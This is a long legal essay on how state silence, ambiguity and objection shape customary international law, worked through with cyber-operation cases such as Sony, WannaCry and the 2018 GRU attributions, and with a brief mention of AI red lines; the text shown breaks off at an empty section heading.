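# State silence and ambiguity in international law: cyber operations and the prospects for AI red lines

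## How customary law forms and what silence counts for

Customary international law is the unwritten part of the law between states. Because there is no international parliament, states make most international law themselves. They do this either by signing treaties, which bind only the parties, or by acting alike in the belief that the law requires or permits what they do, until a rule binds them all. Some important fields have few or no treaties and depend almost entirely on custom. Cyber operations, in which one state uses computer code to spy on, disrupt or damage systems in another, are close to being such a field, since states have never concluded a general treaty on what they may do to each other's networks.

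For about two decades, many governments conducted or suffered cyber operations while declining to say which rules applied. Their silence may have amounted to accepting the operations, or it may have left the law unchanged. The same question now arises about proposed "red lines" for artificial intelligence, which would need a treaty or a customary rule before they bound any state. Courts developed most of the doctrine for answering it in earlier disputes about fishing grounds, ship collisions and the location of a temple.

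### Practice and opinio juris

The standard account of how to identify customary law comes from the International Law Commission (2022), a United Nations body that codifies and develops international law. It adopted sixteen conclusions on the subject in 2018, with a long commentary, and they appeared in its yearbook in 2022. The conclusions do not bind states, but they follow an approach that governments and courts widely support.

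Anyone who asserts a customary rule must show both a general practice among states and *opinio juris*, with separate evidence for each. *Opinio juris* is a state's acceptance that the law requires, permits or forbids the practice. A practice that states follow only from habit or convenience is not enough. The Commission's example of practice without *opinio juris* is the red carpet. Governments almost always roll one out for visiting heads of state, but none thinks the law requires it. Governments also refrain from arresting these visitors, and they do consider that a legal duty. Because the two practices are equally regular, an observer could not tell from state behaviour alone which of them is law.

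Physical acts such as troop movements can count as practice, and so can diplomatic notes, statutes, court judgments and conduct around UN resolutions. The Commission ranks none of these above the others in the abstract. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though not perfectly so, and it must include the states most involved in the activity. For example, nobody could establish a rule on navigation without considering what coastal states do. No minimum period applies, but some time has to pass. The conduct of companies and campaign groups is not practice, although governments' reactions to it may be.

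The Commission finds it hard to see how a state's confidential acts could contribute to custom until other states know of them. Inaction can count as practice, but only where a state consciously refrains from acting, and this cannot simply be assumed. For example, a state that has never switched off a foreign power grid may be obeying a rule, or it may lack the means.

The clearest evidence of opinio juris is a public statement, made on a state's behalf, that the law allows, requires or prohibits something. Published legal opinions, military manuals and diplomatic correspondence also help. Acts motivated by courtesy or political expediency do not. A state can also cancel the legal effect of its own conduct through what it says, for example by paying for damage to a foreign embassy while insisting that the money is a gift. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court,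 held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that a state confirms a recognised rule if it breaks the rule but defends itself by claiming an exception to it. Even an insincere defence can therefore support a rule more than silence does.

### When silence counts as acceptance

Under Conclusion 10(3), a "failure to react over time to a practice" may serve as evidence of opinio juris only if states "were in a position to react" and "the circumstances called for some reaction". Silence that meets both conditions is still only evidence, which an assessor weighs with everything else.

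The International Law Commission's commentary explains that the conditions are meant to exclude silences unrelated to legality. A state is in a position to react if it has enough time and ability to respond and either knows of the practice or must be assumed to know because the practice is so widely publicized. Circumstances call for a reaction when, for instance, the practice affects the silent state's own interests or rights, usually for the worse.

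The *Lotus* judgment of 1927 shows why the screening matters. The ICJ's predecessor had to decide whether Turkey could prosecute over a collision at sea involving a French ship. France pointed out that states had rarely prosecuted in such cases unless the ship flew their own flag, and inferred a rule against doing so. The court disagreed because the record showed only that states had often abstained, not that they felt obliged to. It then considered earlier collisions in which Italian and Belgian courts had prosecuted over French and German ships, and thought France and Germany were unlikely to have stayed silent if they had believed the prosecutions unlawful. The court therefore gave no weight to states' failure to prosecute, but a good deal of weight to their failure to object when another state acted against them.

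Lawyers call silence of the latter sort acquiescence. It counts as consent because the state knew of a claim or practice and others could expect it to react. Azaria (2024), in *State Silence as Acceptance*, describes acquiescence as a presumption. A court cannot know what a government thinks but must still reach a decision, so it presumes acceptance when certain conditions hold. One justification is that governments usually protest when someone encroaches on their rights, so silence probably means acceptance. Azaria concedes that this is not enough, because a government may keep quiet to preserve its options or avoid diplomatic consequences. The other justification is that states need predictable legal relations and a way for the law to develop. Meeting those needs means accepting some mistakes about a silent state's real view, so the conditions are strict. By Azaria's count, the share of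 ICJ decisions that considered state silence rose from 20% in 1947–1949 to 84% in 2010–2019.

The Commission never fully explained which circumstances call for a reaction. Azaria (2026), in *State silence in international law*, a talk to the Council of Europe's legal advisers, proposed a minimum drawn from the case law. Another state must have made an assertive, determinate and consistently held claim about what the law is, and the claim must affect the silent state's rights. Once a claim meets this minimum, the clearer and more widespread it is, the more other states should respond, the more readily a court will assume they knew of it, and the less time they have to respond.

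The decided cases, as Azaria sets them out, give some idea of scale:

- On time, nearly five years of American silence about Canadian exploration permits was too short in *Gulf of Maine* (1984), while almost thirty years without a Malaysian protest was enough in *Pedra Branca* (2008), a dispute with Singapore over an island.
- On knowledge, the ICJ held in the *Anglo-Norwegian Fisheries* case (1951) that Britain, a North Sea maritime power with fishing interests in the area, could not have been ignorant of a Norwegian decree of 1869.
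- On consistency, Kenya lost the argument that Somalia had acquiesced in a sea boundary (2021), because Kenya's own legislation contradicted its claim. The court also took account of the civil war that left Somalia without a fully working government from 1991 to 2005.

Courts have been less willing to excuse silence caused by weakness short of state collapse. In *Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962), the ICJ held Siam, now Thailand, to a map it had not objected to. Siam had lacked the technical capacity to map its border and had asked French officials to do it. Their map put the temple in Cambodia, then a French protectorate. According to Azaria, courts have also rarely accepted good neighbourliness, domestic politics or economic need as an excuse for silence.

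Most of these precedents concern two states and a piece of territory, whereas a general customary rule binds everyone, so they should be applied with some care. As Azaria recounts, the British scholar Iain MacGibbon pointed out in 1957 that other states can help to establish a right merely by tolerating its exercise. For a prohibition, he thought it reasonable to look mainly for opinio juris, some sign that states regard themselves as under a duty. The Commission did not adopt this distinction, and its Conclusion 10(3) applies to rights and obligations alike. But the underlying point seems right as a matter of evidence, because when one state acts and the rest say nothing, one can infer from their silence at most that the act was allowed.

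Each state owes some obligations, such as the ban on aggression, to all the others (*erga omnes*), and every state may complain of a breach. Azaria rejects the idea that every state must therefore object when somebody proposes a new exception or lose the argument by default, because the right to complain is discretionary and a failure to use it should not carry a penalty. Azaria adds that if universal silence were enough to change these rules, which protect the whole community, they would be the easiest to erode. This reasoning is persuasive, but no international court has ruled on the question. Government legal advisers who answered an anonymous questionnaire from Azaria's research project disagreed about whether third states should react, and some said they did not know.

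### Silence, ambiguity and open objection

Silence here means that a state takes no public legal position on a rule or on an incident to which the rule might apply. It has legal meaning only under the conditions above.

A statement is ambiguous if it leaves open which rule applies or whether anyone broke it. Its effect depends on which state makes it. If the acting state gives shifting or purely political reasons for what it did, other states have no definite legal claim to respond to, so their silence cannot amount to accepting one. Azaria asks what exactly the silent states would be accepting, and concludes that vague and inconsistent claims leave the law unchanged. If the victim state calls an operation "irresponsible" and says nothing more, it has still reacted, so the argument that it acquiesced looks weak. But it has not said that the law forbids the operation, so the statement is very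 weak evidence of a prohibition.

Open objection is a public statement that a proposed rule does not exist or that states should not adopt it. If enough states object, the rule never forms. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ found no opinio juris because states were "profoundly divided" over whether the record of non-use reflected a legal duty.

If only one or a few states object, the rule can still form, but a state that objects persistently is exempt from it. The International Law Commission sets out this persistent objector doctrine in Conclusion 15. The state must object clearly while the rule is still forming, make the objection known to other states, and maintain it afterwards, though it need not repeat it on every occasion. An objection made after the rule has formed does not exempt the state. The Commission's example is the territorial sea, the belt of water that belongs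 to a coastal state. Some states opposed the emerging rule that allowed a belt of up to twelve miles, preferring three, four or six. They might have kept their exemption, but they gave up their objections as part of a wider bargain on the law of the sea. The Commission left open whether a state can use this doctrine against peremptory norms, the small class of rules, such as the ban on torture, from which no state may depart.

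A state that dislikes an emerging rule but does not say so gets none of this protection. Silence keeps its options open only while the law is unsettled. If the rule forms, it binds that state along with the others.

### What *Quantum of Silence* found

The fullest study of silence in a single field is *Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019), which covers the law on when states may use force. It examines how scholars have used silence in legal arguments and what silence can properly contribute to them. It defines silence as the lack of a publicly discernible response, either to conduct that reflects a legal position or to an explicit statement of one. It also catalogues more than 400 letters in which states reported acts of self-defence to the UN Security Council between October 1945 and the end of 2018, as Article 51 of the UN Charter requires.

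They conclude that no amount of silence has clear doctrinal force. Only what they call qualified silence may have legal effects, and they caution against presuming it lightly. They argue for a strong presumption, which evidence can rebut, that silence alone does not amount to accepting a claim about the use of force.

Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019), in *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law*, found that scholars who treated silence as legally significant did so, more often than not, to support wider rights to use force. Their examples include Israel's 1976 raid on Entebbe, Colombia's 2008 attack on a guerrilla camp in Ecuador, and the campaign against Islamic State in Syria from 2014. The debate over drone strikes fits the same pattern. Schweiger (2019), in *'Targeted killing' and the lack of acquiescence*, notes that participants have often invoked government silence as acquiescence.

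The catalogue also showed that the UN does not routinely tell all its members about the self-defence letters, so many states may have stayed silent because they had never heard of the claim. Azaria would treat states outside the Security Council as knowing of a letter only once the UN Secretariat has published it in its official record of the Council's practice.

How far this applies to other fields is debatable. Lewis and colleagues rest part of their case on the special status of the rules on force, and a field with less weighty norms might need a weaker presumption. But the point about knowledge does not depend on the status of the rules, because states can miss a letter addressed to the Security Council and can more easily miss a cyber operation that someone is trying to hide.

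### A secret operation, worked through

Suppose state A secretly disables the servers of a ministry in state B. B says nothing in public, and neither do forty other states.

The forty states do not know that anything has happened, so they cannot react, and their silence is not evidence of anything. In Azaria's account, covert acts do not start the law-making process for states that are unaware of them. *Why Silence Isn't (Always) Golden*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, applies the same reasoning to espionage.

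B's case depends on what B has found out. If its engineers blame a faulty update, B is as ignorant as everybody else. If its investigators trace the attack to A, then B knows, has suffered the harm itself, and after a reasonable time comes closer to meeting the test than any other state. But A has still asserted no right. A state can make a legal claim through conduct alone, but the claim has to be determinate, and an operation designed to be deniable hardly looks like one. If anything, the secrecy suggests that A doubted its right to act. An episode known only to A and B also could not do much to support a general rule. At most, it would be one small piece of evidence about custom between them.

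Next, a newspaper prints leaked documents showing that A did it, and A declines to comment. B can no longer plead ignorance. The Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog holds that when such conduct is public, a victim that fails to protest can be taken to accept its legality. That conclusion seems premature if Azaria is right about the need for a determinate claim, since A has still not said what it thinks it may do. But there is now a real risk that B's silence will be taken as acceptance, and the risk grows with time. B may explain its silence in some other way, such as by citing doubts about the documents or a delicate trade negotiation. The Commission allows for such explanations, though courts have seldom found them convincing.

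Once the operation is public, the forty states know about it, but little else changes. Their own ministries were unaffected, so unless A breached an obligation it owed to all states, it is hard to say what in the circumstances called on them to respond. A few of them may be in a different position. In cases about the use of force, Azaria would look for a reaction from Security Council members and perhaps from states in the region, but disabling servers may fall well short of force.

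The position of the forty changes more if A drops the secrecy altogether. Suppose A announces that international law lets any state disable a foreign government's servers so long as nobody is hurt, and repeats this for several years while carrying out more operations. Other states can now respond to a definite legal claim that concerns every government that runs a server. Continued silence from B would be fairly strong evidence that it accepts the claim. Silence from the forty would, for the first time, also be some evidence of acceptance, but not enough to establish a general rule. The world has more than 190 states, and the International Law Commission looks for broad and representative acceptance with little or no objection. It does allow a rule to rest on the acts of a few states, provided that the inaction of the others reflects acceptance of the rule as law.

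B could have prevented most of this with a one-sentence public statement that the operation was unlawful. That statement would have blocked the inference against B and also counted as evidence that a prohibition exists.

### Voluntary norms, binding rules and AI red lines

A voluntary norm is an agreed standard of state behaviour that is not legally binding. States can follow one for years without creating custom, because practice that they feel legally free to abandon does not count towards it. A UN resolution endorsing the norm cannot by itself turn it into custom, though it may be evidence of what states accept or help a rule to develop.

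A binding rule is one that a state is legally obliged to obey, through custom or a treaty it has joined. A state that breaks one incurs legal responsibility, which other states can invoke.

An AI red line is a proposed ban on a specified AI use, behaviour or capability, regardless of its benefits. One example would be a ban on letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. States could adopt the same red line as either a voluntary norm or a binding rule.

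## The view that silence is a strategy

A government that stays silent can lose its chance to resist a claim or an unwelcome rule. Yet governments with capable hackers and well-staffed legal departments declined for years to say how international law applies to cyber operations. One explanation is that they stayed silent deliberately, because a settled rule would have restrained their own operations along with everyone else's.

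States were never completely silent. In 2013 a UN expert group of fifteen states agreed that existing international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. A successor group of twenty added in 2015 that this includes the right of self-defence and the main principles of the law of armed conflict. But a government can agree to all of that without taking a position on whether a particular operation, such as wiping a company's hard drives or copying a ministry's e-mails, is lawful, and most governments said very little about such questions.

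### Efrony and Shany's eleven incidents

The main evidence for the strategic reading comes from Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany's *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (*American Journal of International Law*, 2018). The rule book is the *Tallinn Manual*, in which a group of international lawyers set out how they think existing law governs cyber operations. A NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia sponsored the project, but the manual is not an official NATO document and no state has to follow it. The first edition (2013) covered cyber warfare, and the second (2017) added the far more common operations that fall short of war. Efrony and Shany tested whether states accepted the manual's rules by examining state behaviour in eleven incidents.

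They limited the study to incidents after the manual's first edition appeared, when governments could have used it. That ruled out the best-known early cases, including the attacks on Estonia in 2007 and the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. The cut-off was not strict, since at least two of the campaigns they discuss began in 2012. They looked for candidates in the running lists of major incidents kept by two American think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Council on Foreign Relations. The Center's list covers attacks on government agencies and on defence and high-tech companies, as well as economic crimes with losses above a million dollars.

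In each incident the victim government had to decide whether to acknowledge the operation, whether to blame another state, whether to invoke international law, and how to respond. After the attacks on American banks in 2012 and 2013, the United States acknowledged the attacks, linked them publicly to Iran and responded, but it treated them as crimes under American law and did not invoke international law. It asked other governments for help during the attacks. In March 2016 the Justice Department charged seven Iranians, who it alleged had worked for entities sponsored by Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A Manhattan prosecutor said that these were "no ordinary crimes", and the head of the FBI promised that by calling out the culprits "we will change behavior".

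Efrony and Shany's headline findings are cautious. They conclude that it is unclear whether states are ready to accept the Tallinn rules, that states differ in how much they want legal certainty, and that a growing need to respond to attacks jointly may make the rules more attractive. They go further in describing the overall pattern as a "policy of silence and ambiguity", one that preserves operational flexibility. They infer three strategies from it:

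- **Optionality** means treating international law as something a government may pick up or leave alone, incident by incident.
- **Parallel tracks** means that a government keeps up its general commitment to international law while dealing with actual incidents by other means, some of them covert.
- **Gradations in enforcement** means that a victim tolerates some operations, condemns others and punishes a few, without announcing where the lines are.

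Each of these lets a government put off deciding what the law is until it knows whether it will be accusing or defending itself.

Eleven prominent incidents cannot show how often states keep quiet. The sample probably understates silence, because no public list can include operations that both attacker and victim managed to hide. It is better suited to showing what governments do once an incident is in the news and they have to decide what to say.

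### What officials said in four cases

From 2012 onwards, attackers used malicious software called Shamoon against companies and public bodies in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, erasing hard drives and shutting down networks. Many people suspected Iran. According to *The Sound of Silence* (Sander 2019), neither government had publicly blamed any state or state-backed group, or openly taken any measures in response, by the time the paper was written.

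The United States was much more forthcoming after the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, in which a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace did tens of millions of dollars of damage to the company's computers. Washington named North Korea as the culprit and imposed sanctions on ten people and three organisations connected with its government. North Korea's internet also went down that December, and according to Sander many observers believe this was a covert American reply. On the law, however, Secretary of State John Kerry said only that North Korea had shown "flagrant disregard for international norms". President Obama called the attack "an act of cyber vandalism", a phrase with no clear legal meaning. If the covert reply happened, Sony is a good example of parallel tracks, because the United States responded both publicly and secretly without explaining the legal basis for its complaint.

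The WannaCry attack in 2017 was bigger, and more governments joined in the blame. The software locked the data on hundreds of thousands of Windows computers around the world, including in Britain's National Health Service. Britain blamed North Korea in October. In December the US homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, did the same, with the support of Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. Sander notes that Bossert did not mention international law or announce any countermeasures. Lord Ahmad, the British minister for cyber issues, confirmed that "international law applies online as it does offline", but did not say whether WannaCry had violated it.

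The October 2018 accusations against Russia went furthest. Britain and its allies blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, for a long series of operations against political institutions, businesses, media and sport. One had hit Ukraine's finance, energy and government sectors and then spread to businesses elsewhere in Europe. According to the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*, the GRU had acted "in flagrant violation of international law". Digital Watch's *UK and partners attribute series of cyber-attacks to Russia* quotes the Foreign Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, on the GRU's desire to operate "without regard to international law or established norms". Neither Hunt nor the officials said which rule Russia had broken. Sander adds that they grouped the different operations together, although wiping a bank's data and stealing a sports agency's files could raise quite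 different legal questions.

Britain's close allies described the same campaign on the same day but did not adopt its wording. Canada accused Russia of "a disregard for international law", which stops short of alleging that Russia broke it. Australia made its accusation alongside Britain's, as DW's *UK, Australia blame Russia for global cyberattacks* (2018) reported, but the Inter-American Juridical Committee, an advisory body of the Organization of American States, found that neither Australia nor New Zealand referred to international law. Both complained of "malicious cyber activity".

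Sander groups all four cases under the heading of silence, but they differ in how much was left unsaid. Saudi Arabia and Qatar said nothing. The United States, over Sony and WannaCry, made political attributions but said nothing about the law. Britain was ambiguous in 2018, alleging a breach of international law without identifying the rule. The difference affects what each government gave up. Public condemnation protects a victim against the charge of acquiescence. A government that wants to protest and keep its options open may therefore prefer to condemn an attack without identifying a rule, which leaves others nothing to quote back when its own agencies do something similar.

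### Egan's warning

The US government knew that this kind of reticence could be dangerous. Brian Egan, the State Department's Legal Adviser and most senior lawyer, discussed the problem in a November 2016 speech at Berkeley, *International Law and Stability in Cyberspace* (Egan, 2016). He observed that states rarely said publicly how the law applied to specific cyber activities, and warned that their "relative silence" could leave states guessing about one another's legal views. During an incident, a government that guessed wrong might misread the other side's actions, respond too strongly, and escalate the incident into conflict.

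Egan also worried about who would make the law. He saw "a relative vacuum" of public practice and *opinio juris*, which private groups such as the Tallinn experts were filling. He praised their work but pointed out that their interpretations might not match what most states did or believed. He advised governments to publish their views, preferably before an incident forced them to, since stating a legal position is often easier when nobody has been accused. Just Security's *US Transparency Regarding International Law in Cyberspace* welcomed the speech as a push for transparency that other states "desperately needed" to follow.

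The speech was itself selective, though. Egan said firmly that international law does not prohibit intelligence-gathering abroad as such, on the grounds that nearly all states do it. Egan was just as firm that a cyber operation against another country's ability to hold an election would clearly violate the rule against intervention. But much of what states do to each other's networks falls between spying and sabotaging an election. The central question there is when an unwelcome operation violates the target state's sovereignty, and Egan said only that government lawyers were continuing "to study carefully" where the line lay.

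Parts of the US government appear to have had more of a position than they published, which suggests that their silence was not simply indecision. In 2014 Admiral Michael Rogers, the nominee to lead both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, told a Senate committee that the criteria for assessing events in cyberspace were classified. He also expected other countries to go on applying their own definitions of a use of force "for the foreseeable future". If the criteria were classified, the government had done at least some of the legal thinking and chosen not to share it. It may have wanted freedom to attack, or it may have feared that an adversary who knew the threshold would operate just below it.

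### The glass house dilemma

*On the Shelf, But Close at Hand* (Mačák, 2019) gives the best account of why a powerful state might prefer unsettled law. In most fields, strong states want permissive rules, weak states want restrictive ones, and both say so. Naval powers, for instance, have argued for freedom of the seas, while coastal states have tried to extend their control farther from shore.

Cyber operations upset this arrangement, because the countries best able to attack through networks also tend to depend on networks the most. They want permissive rules for their own attacks and restrictive rules for attacks against them, a conflict Mačák calls the glass house dilemma. Because this conflict exists within a single government, even a state that would like to clarify the law may struggle to settle on an interpretation. Mačák contrasts this with the negotiations over outer space in the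 1960s, where the divisions ran between the communist and capitalist blocs and between countries with and without space programmes.

Mačák's example is Britain in 2018. In a speech that May, the Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, rejected the idea that interfering with another state's computer networks without its consent violates that state's sovereignty, saying there was "no such rule" in current international law. Five months later British officials accused Russia of such interference. They said the GRU was almost certainly responsible for stealing e-mails from a television station and trying to get into computers at the Foreign Office and a defence laboratory.

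If Britain had accepted the Tallinn rule on sovereignty, it would have had part of a case. Mačák doubts that the intrusion into the television station broke the rule, because the Tallinn experts thought an intrusion must at least stop something from working, and copying e-mails does not. The case seems stronger for the Foreign Office and the laboratory. Under the manual, altering or deleting data in a way that disrupts diplomacy or key defence work could violate sovereignty even without physical damage, so the outcome would depend on what the GRU did or meant to do. But Wright had already said that the rule did not exist, and Mačák thinks this probably explains why the October accusation included no legal reasoning.

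In Mačák's terms, Britain was interpreting the law down for offence and up for defence. Interpreting it up has a practical benefit, because a state that suffers a violation may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the offender stop. Wright had said that this applies to cyber operations too. By alleging a violation without specifying it, Britain kept that option available and avoided giving Russia or anyone else a standard to apply to British operations.

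Britain's allies were also carrying out offensive cyber operations. The *New York Times* reported in the same month that US Cyber Command had been targeting individual Russian hackers to deter them from interfering in the American midterm elections. A broad rule against tampering with foreign systems might well have prohibited that operation.

### The dilemma in numbers

The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the incentives. Suppose a state carries out 10 cyber operations a year, each worth 3 units to it, and suffers 8, each doing it 4 units of harm. It gains 30 and loses 32. If speaking clearly would bring about a rule that ends all of its own operations and deters a quarter of those against it, the state would avoid two attacks, or 8 units of harm, but give up the 30 units it gained from its own operations. It would be 22 units worse off.

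A clear rule is worthwhile for the state only if it saves more than 30 of the 32 units lost to attacks, which means deterring about 94% of attacks. Few governments would expect a legal rule to do that, especially when attackers can hide who they are.

By contrast, a state that carries out only one operation a year gives up 3 by speaking and saves 8, for a net gain of 5. A rule that deterred about a tenth of attacks would be enough to make speaking worthwhile.

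| | Yearly result if silent | Yearly result with a rule that deters a quarter of attacks | Deterrence needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| State running 10 operations | 30 − 32 = −2 | 0 − 24 = −24 | 93.75% |
| State running 1 operation | 3 − 32 = −29 | 0 − 24 = −24 | about 9.4% |

The busy state loses slightly under the present arrangement but still prefers it. Its officials could therefore complain sincerely about foreign hacking while its lawyers avoid the rule that would address it.

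The result depends on the assumptions. If the rule stopped only half of the busy state's operations, say because it banned sabotage but not spying, the state would need to deter only 47% of attacks to break even. If the average attack did 15 units of damage instead of 4, deterring a quarter of attacks would be enough. Efrony and Shany suggest that states may become more receptive to the Tallinn rules as the need for a joint response grows. One way to understand this is that the same rule benefits a state more when the attacks it deters are more damaging.

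A state can also choose an option between silence and clarity by accusing its attackers of breaking international law without naming a rule, roughly as Britain did in October 2018. If the busy state does this and deters just one of the eight attacks, it saves 4 and gives up nothing, which is better than it would do by either keeping quiet or speaking plainly.

The weakest assumption is that a state can produce a rule by speaking. One government's statement may do very little to create customary law, yet that government will find it embarrassing to act against what it said. Suppose the state with one operation gives it up for certain, in return for only a chance that the rule will form. Speaking is then worthwhile only if that chance is above 37.5%, and for most small states it would be far lower. They might do better to wait for others to speak first, so silence can be a rational choice even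 for a state with very little offensive activity to protect.

### Inferring motives from conduct

Governments seldom publish their reasons for staying silent, so the view that silence is a strategy depends on inference. Efrony and Shany could observe what victims did, but not their deliberations. Weak evidence or fear of escalation would often lead to the same conduct as a deliberate strategy. Sander mentions technical problems of attribution and geopolitical sensitivities as well as the wish for operational flexibility. Sander also adds a motive unrelated to hacking, a concern that new rules would legitimise repression by other states. The United States gave that reason openly in 2012 when it rejected a code of conduct proposed by China and Russia, saying that the code would "only legitimize repressive state practices".

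Weak evidence is the easiest explanation for silence to test. It should keep a government from naming a culprit, but once the government has named one, weak evidence gives it less reason to leave out the law. American officials were confident enough to accuse North Korea publicly over Sony and WannaCry, and to impose sanctions over Sony, so doubts about who was responsible cannot easily explain why they did not invoke international law. In their October 2018 statements, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all blamed Russia but differed on whether to mention international law. If each was sure enough to make the accusation, the difference in wording probably had another cause. That cause could still be something other than strategy, such as honest disagreement about the law or press officers working in a hurry.

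Fear of escalation is harder to rule out. A president who says "vandalism" may be trying to calm things down, and a formal allegation of illegality can create pressure at home to respond. But the United States did not seem anxious to avoid every provocation, since it sanctioned North Korean officials and may have shut down the country's internet. A deniable response is plausibly less provocative than a public legal claim, though, because the other side can ignore it without losing face. Nothing in the public record of the Sony case rules out this explanation.

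If silence is strategic, the states with the most operations to protect should say the least. The record is mixed. The United States, one of the most active states, was also among the first to speak. In a 2012 speech, Egan's predecessor, Harold Koh, insisted that cyberspace is not a "law-free zone". Britain openly objected to the sovereignty rule, denying that it existed, and this caused difficulty when it wanted to accuse Russia. These governments seem to have avoided commitment on particular points where a restrictive answer would have limited their own operations. The evidence for this narrower claim is better than the evidence for a general policy of silence. A Pentagon legal assessment in 1999, a decade before the United States had a cyber command, said that an unauthorised intrusion into another country's computers might well count as a violation of its sovereignty. By 2017 the department's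 general counsel had issued a memorandum that was hard to reconcile with that view. The timing fits Mačák's dilemma, though a change of lawyers or of legal thinking could produce the same shift.

Shamoon fits the strategic reading least well. Saudi Arabia and Qatar suffered serious damage and were not known for large offensive cyber programmes, so by the reasoning above they had comparatively little freedom of action to preserve by staying silent. The suspected attacker, Iran, was also a powerful neighbour. They may have been keeping their options open in Efrony and Shany's sense, but they may equally have lacked proof or judged that a public accusation would do more harm than good.

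## The view that silence is prudent or useful

Saudi Arabia and Qatar had little hacking of their own to protect, yet they kept quiet about Shamoon. A government may have respectable reasons for staying silent, and some lawyers go further and argue that silence can do good. Sander made the fullest version of this case in 2019, while accepting that governments want freedom to operate. Sander objected that critics treated state silence as a single thing and assumed it was bad. Governments were leaving different things unsaid, about different kinds of operation, for different reasons.

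### Three kinds of operation

Sander sorts peacetime operations by what they do. A cyber attack alters, disrupts or destroys a foreign state's systems or data. Cyber espionage copies information and leaves the systems working. An information operation covertly spreads false, abusive or manipulative material online to shift political opinion in another country, and it need not involve breaking into any system. Russia's campaign around the 2016 American election is the best-known example. All three types fall short of a prohibited use of force, and one campaign can combine them.

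Sander asks what a government leaves unsaid (the target of its silence), which states are silent about which rules (its scope), and why (its rationale).

After a cyber attack, a government may not even say whether it was attacked. When Iran's centrifuges began spinning out of control, Iran did not immediately know whether to suspect sabotage or its own operating teams. A government that is sure it was attacked may still not say who did it, how it responded or which rule it thinks the attacker broke.

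Sander also gives reasons for silence that are unrelated to keeping the law flexible. Naming an attacker reveals that the victim has identified it, and may expose the victim's weak points and its skill at tracing intruders. An accusation can also disrupt negotiations on other subjects. Sander quotes Jack Goldsmith and Stuart Russell, who argue that publicity can be self-defeating for a country with no effective reply, because a visible loss followed by inaction invites more attacks. Invoking the law may add little to a victim's options, since countermeasures must meet conditions on notice and proportionality. Officials drafting a joint statement with allies may also disagree about which rule applies.

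These are good reasons for hiding an incident or playing it down, but much weaker reasons for refusing to say in general terms what the law is. A government that publishes its view when no incident is under way, as Egan advised, reveals no vulnerability and accuses nobody.

### Information operations and the fear of censorship

Sander's best example of useful silence concerns online content. China, Russia and the other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group, have long wanted international rules for it. Their 2009 agreement defined "information war" to include spreading material harmful to the "spiritual, moral and cultural spheres" of other states. In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN a draft code of conduct. It called on states to curb information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines another country's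 stability or its "spiritual and cultural environment". Many readers saw the draft as a defence of internet censorship.

The United States and EU members generally declined to discuss content in global forums and kept to technical threats such as malware. They did not oppose content regulation in principle. American law punishes child pornography and material support for foreign terrorist organisations, and Germany requires large social media platforms to remove illegal posts or risk fines of up to €50 million. Sander attributes this reluctance to a fear that a treaty would make much harsher controls elsewhere seem respectable.

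The same fear may have shaped the American response to Russian interference in the 2016 election campaign. President Obama accused Russia of violating "established international norms of behavior" but did not allege a breach of international law. Sander thinks the administration may have worried about how Russia would use a legal accusation. If the United States had said that covertly influencing another country's political debate violates that country's sovereignty, Russia could have said the same of a foreign-funded group that documents police abuse or trains election monitors.

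This concern is a serious reason to avoid a broad rule, but it justifies less silence than it first appears to. The United States publicly rejected the draft code in 2012 and gave its reasons, and that objection provided most of the protection against such a rule. The United States did not say how existing law treats foreign election propaganda, but it could have made a narrow statement on that point. Egan had made one a few weeks before Obama spoke, when he condemned interference with a country's ability to hold an election without addressing what foreigners may publish.

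Sander returned to the subject with Duncan Hollis in *State silence and the international law of cyberspace*, a chapter in the collection *State Silence Across International Law* (Azaria, 2025). Sander and Hollis (2025) want lawyers to recognise two further kinds of silence. "Partial" silence is a reaction that leaves out international law, as when the United States sanctioned North Korea over the Sony hack. "Catalysing" silence lets other forms of regulation develop, such as voluntary norms or the work of private experts. Egan had described much the same thing as a dangerous vacuum. Whether it is dangerous surely depends on who fills the vacuum and whether governments later take any notice.

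### Slow law and moving technology

Efrony and Shany took the gap between the Tallinn rules and state conduct as a sign that governments doubted whether those rules applied. Nicholas Tsagourias, in a reply that Sander cites, saw a legal order still being developed. He uses the jurist Oscar Schachter's comparison of law to a three-storey building, with general values and principles on the top floor, specific rules on the middle floor and actual conduct on the ground floor. By 2019 states had agreed on principles such as sovereignty and non-intervention, and they were carrying out operations, making accusations and imposing sanctions, but they had not finished developing the specific rules.

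Tsagourias saw "no reason to despair" at this, since environmental law had also developed slowly. Selective enforcement was not unique to cyberspace either. States make, interpret and enforce international law themselves, and they have always decided on largely political grounds whether to call something a violation.

The comparison shows that slow rule-making is normal, but not that rules are on their way, because a slow process and a stalled one look much alike for the first decade or two. The states building rules in Tsagourias's account are also fairly vocal. They make claims and counterclaims, publish strategies and bring indictments, so the argument is a better defence of delay than of silence.

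A more direct reason to wait is that the technology is changing. The law of armed conflict forbids armies to direct attacks at civilians, but it is not always clear which cyber operations count as attacks. Bombing clearly does, and so does using code to wreck a generator. Code that deletes a population register or freezes a payment system for a day, without physical damage, is a less clear case. The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether loss of data or loss of function is enough. Bobenrieth and Watts (2024), in *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*, report that governments disagree too. Israel counts only physical damage, while the French defence ministry counts any loss of service, even if it is temporary and reversible. A government that had chosen between these positions twenty years ago would have had little idea what its own cyber operations would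 look like.

Israel's government has given a reason of this kind for largely refraining from specific statements on how particular rules apply. It said that forming its views was "a meticulous and delicate process" requiring legal and practical research. A national contribution to the United Nations compendium of 2021 likewise calls the work "an iterative process", in which states form views and exchange them. But that process requires states to share initial views that they can then revise. The same contribution adds that knowing each other's positions may make states more predictable even where they disagree. Both points support publishing provisional views, which a government can date and promise to review.

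### States that cannot yet speak

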